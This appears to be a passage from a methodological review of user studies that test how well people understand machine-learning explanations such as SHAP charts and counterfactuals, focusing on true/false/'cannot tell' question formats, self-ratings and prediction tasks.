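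The large difference for the decision surface comes from the pair of explanations that shared a statement. With a different statement, it was much smaller or absent. The doubtful answer key for the displayed model may partly explain this. Still, a single score for "awareness of limits" would combine several abilities that may be largely unrelated, such as knowing that a counterfactual doesn't rank inputs and knowing that a bar without a sign doesn't show a direction.

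### Education, graph reading and experience

More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement. With each step up in education, such as from a bachelor's to a graduate degree, participants judged about 0.17 more of the four undeterminable statements correctly. Someone with a graduate degree would get about half a statement more right than a high school graduate. Education might help people reason about explanations, but it also gives them practice at taking tests. Self-rated knowledge of machine learning had no significant relationship with the scores.

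The result for graph literacy is harder to explain. Two of the four explanations were charts, yet people who did better on the graph-reading test did worse on the supported statements (correlation −0.20, 95% confidence interval about −0.33 to −0.06). Unreliable scores can't be the reason, since random noise pulls correlations towards zero. Greater caution among good graph readers doesn't seem to be the reason either. Choosing "cannot tell" more readily should have improved their scores on the undeterminable statements, but graph literacy had no significant relationship with those scores. The result counts against the test if it is real, but it may be a fluke, since Xuan and colleagues tested many relationships, or a scoring error, which someone could look for in the published data.

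They also conclude that people who had taken part in similar studies before were better at understanding what explanations convey. But experienced participants got an average of 2.50 supported statements right, and the others got 2.51. The conclusion rests on a regression in which the effect of experience can vary with education, so the coefficient of 1.35 for experience is not an average difference. The estimated advantage shrinks by 0.35 with each level of education. If the five levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the advantage is about 0.65 for high school graduates and about zero for people with a bachelor's degree.

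One of the two averages is probably also a misprint. Participants overall got an average of about 2.55 supported statements right, which is impossible if the two groups averaged 2.50 and 2.51. Correcting either figure would leave only a small difference between the groups.

### Tests with other answer options

Other researchers have tested people's understanding without always offering "cannot tell" as an answer. Their results show what the option can add and where it would cause problems.

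Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, asked 80 people to advise Marianne, a fictional customer who wanted to understand the price of her car insurance. Everyone saw a page showing how much each factor had raised or lowered the price. Some versions added background information, such as an insurance expert's remarks on each factor, and some let people explore how changes such as a different car would affect the price. Participants marked 22 statements "true", "false" or "I don't know".

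| Version | Statements right, out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14.4 | 3.65 |
| With background | 15.9 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.3 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.1 | 4.79 |

Background information and exploration both raised satisfaction significantly. Neither had a significant effect on the scores, although background information came close (p = 0.06). A company that measured only satisfaction would have concluded that exploration helped customers, even though there was no sign that it improved understanding.

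A separate "cannot tell" option could have distinguished people who were confused from people who had noticed that the page didn't give enough information to decide. However, the right answer might then have depended on the version. Marianne's own figures don't show whether a powerful car raises other customers' prices, but an expert's remark might. The researchers would have needed a different answer key for each version, and the totals would no longer have been directly comparable.

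Some of the statements would also have needed rewording. One type said that a factor "would probably have a different impact on the prediction for another person". This tests whether people know that the figures are specific to Marianne. But a participant could reasonably answer "cannot tell", because figures for one customer don't show how the model treats anyone else.

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of showing how much each factor contributed to a predicted house price. Their two experiments involved 546 people in total. The same numbers appeared in a bar chart, a waterfall plot, which lines the bars up end to end from the average price to the predicted one, and a force plot, which squeezes the contributions into a single strip. Each person answered nine questions about each of two designs.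 The bar chart and the waterfall plot did about equally well. The force plot did worse, though less clearly in the second experiment, which used redesigned plots.

Only one of the nine questions had "You cannot tell" as a possible answer. The question was what would happen to the predicted price if a factor increased, which SHAP values alone don't establish. In the first experiment, 91% of participants answered that the price would rise or fall, so at most 9% recognised that the SHAP values were not enough to tell. In the 316-person experiment, even people without a chatbot did better with a similar chart, but they had been told to watch for missing information. Collaris and colleagues suspect that their participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper.

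Offering "cannot tell" as an answer to all nine questions would have shown whether the force plot confused people or led them to misread it. It would also have revealed a problem with the question about which factors would increase the predicted price "if they were not considered by the model". A model trained without a factor might use the remaining ones differently, so a careful reader could justify answering "cannot tell".

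Participants who found a chart more informative tended to score higher, unlike in the insurance study, where satisfaction and scores diverged. But they rated the chart after the quiz and were asked whether it had given them enough information to answer the questions, so people who had struggled would naturally disagree. In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI scored slightly lower. This result is also awkward, but self-rated knowledge of AI is too different from tested graph literacy for one finding to confirm the other.

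### When some groups lack the information

A "cannot tell" option would have changed the results most in *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023). In this experiment, 112 people judged whether individuals earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model. One group saw only the model's predictions. A second also saw the model's confidence, a third saw its past accuracy as well, and a fourth saw all of this plus local and global importance charts. Everyone then took the same nine-question test about the model, with no "cannot tell" option.

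For one question, participants read a description of a person and chose which of eight factors had most influenced the model's prediction. In the group with charts, 64.3% answered correctly, while nobody in the other three groups did.

This is a large difference, but the three groups had never seen a chart of what influenced the model. Random guessing would have given about 10 right answers among their roughly 84 members, so bad luck does not explain why nobody answered correctly. They probably relied on common sense about salaries, which led them to the wrong factor. A "cannot tell" option would have shown how many of them realised they had no way of knowing.

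A "cannot tell" option would also have made the groups harder to compare. It would have been the best answer for three groups and wrong for the fourth. A single accuracy score would therefore have mixed knowledge of the model with awareness of missing information, so the two would have needed separate scores.

Self-ratings did not reflect the difference between the groups. People who had seen only predictions rated their understanding of the model about as highly as people who had seen the charts, and the difference was not significant. Those who had seen how uncertain the model was gave lower ratings than the chart group.

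### Predicting what the model will do

Many researchers test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output for a new case, as Baer and colleagues did with line graphs. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, combined this kind of test with repeated self-ratings. Participants acted as private lenders and studied a table of 16 loan requests, in which colours showed how each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. They then predicted the model's output for six new requests, choosing from five ranges of risk, and twice picked the request with the highest or lowest risk from a set of three.

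The 107 people who took part online got 2.66 of the eight tasks right on average, and the 40 who took part with a moderator got 2.85. Guessing would give about 1.9. Both groups had learned something, but not much. Their ratings of their own understanding, from 1 to 7, changed along the way:

| Time of rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
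| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the prediction tasks | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Online participants rated their understanding significantly lower only after they saw how badly they had done, and their final ratings were below their first ones. Participants with a moderator also lowered their ratings after trying to describe what they understood, perhaps because they took more care over the description, spending about 11 minutes on it compared with 7 minutes online. Chromik and colleagues call this an illusion of explanatory depth, psychologists' term for people's tendency to think they understand something until they have to explain it. Some of the final drop may be a reaction to a low mark. Either way, a researcher who asked for only one rating, straight after people saw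 the model's explanations, would have got the highest figure.

A "cannot tell" option would not have worked in these prediction tasks. Explanations of 16 loans don't determine what a random forest will predict for another loan, so a strict reader could choose "cannot tell" every time. The tasks are useful because they require people to generalize from the loans they have seen. It would make more sense to ask a separate question, such as "Do these 16 explanations establish the answer, or are you estimating?"

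The same reasoning can therefore score well on a prediction task and badly on undeterminable statements. Suppose someone sees one applicant's local importance chart and concludes that more debt lowers every applicant's score. This is true of the loan formula, so the person would predict the bank's decisions well, but they would be marked wrong for calling the statement "true" because the chart doesn't establish it. If the bank used an irregular model instead, the same conclusion would lead to bad predictions.

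Something similar may have happened in the salary experiment. Papantonis and Belle asked two questions about which change to a person's details would reverse the model's prediction. Importance charts don't strictly answer such questions, but people who had seen the charts answered an average of 0.89 more of the two correctly than people who had seen only predictions. Their inferences went beyond the charts and were often correct. Marking such inferences as errors makes sense when testing whether people know what an explanation establishes, but a prediction task is a better test of whether they have a useful picture of the model.

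### Do higher scores lead to better decisions?

Explanations are supposed to help people act, so the scores would mean more if they predicted good decisions. One example is appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

The salary experiment offers some evidence, and it is discouraging. Participants made a judgement, saw the model's help and then gave a final answer. The group with charts did much better on most of the test about the model, but its final answers were no more accurate:

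| Help from the model | Accuracy before help | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| Prediction and certainty | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Prediction, certainty and past accuracy | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| All of these and the charts | 76.7% | 78.3% |

The group with charts was also no better at spotting the model's mistakes in the test. When both the participants and the model were confident, the group's accuracy fell by about 5 points after they saw the model's help, possibly because the charts made them trust the model too much.

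The groups had only about 28 people each, and those with charts started from a fairly high level, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Knowing which factors a model relies on may also be little help in judging whether it is right about a particular person's salary.

This comparison was between groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who understood the model best made the best decisions. The test also didn't measure limit recognition. None of the other studies compared here links people's limit recognition to their later decisions, so the practical value of limit recognition remains an assumption.

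A good test of that assumption would use decisions in which a limit of the explanation matters. For example, participants could see the refused applicant's local importance chart, in which debt has the longest bar. They could then choose whether to advise the applicant to pay off debt, advise them to earn more, or first ask the bank for more information. People who know that the chart doesn't show the effect of changing debt or income should ask for more information more often. Each participant would need to judge far more than four statements, because unreliable scores could hide a real relationship between scores and decisions.

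### What the format offers in return

The true, false and cannot-tell format is cheap to run. Xuan and colleagues paid each participant £2.75, or about £550 for 200 people before any platform fees. By contrast, the 40 moderated sessions on loan requests lasted about 38 minutes each and took about 25 hours of a moderator's time in total. A computer can mark the true, false and cannot-tell answers instantly, and another team can reuse the statements and challenge the answer key if both are published.

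The test's main advantage over ratings and prediction tasks is that a wrong answer can identify a particular mistake. An average of 2.66 correct predictions out of eight is a sign that people understood little about a model, but a designer can't tell what to change from that score. If most people shown a counterfactual accept the statement that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors, the designer can add a sentence saying that the counterfactual doesn't rank the factors and run the test again.
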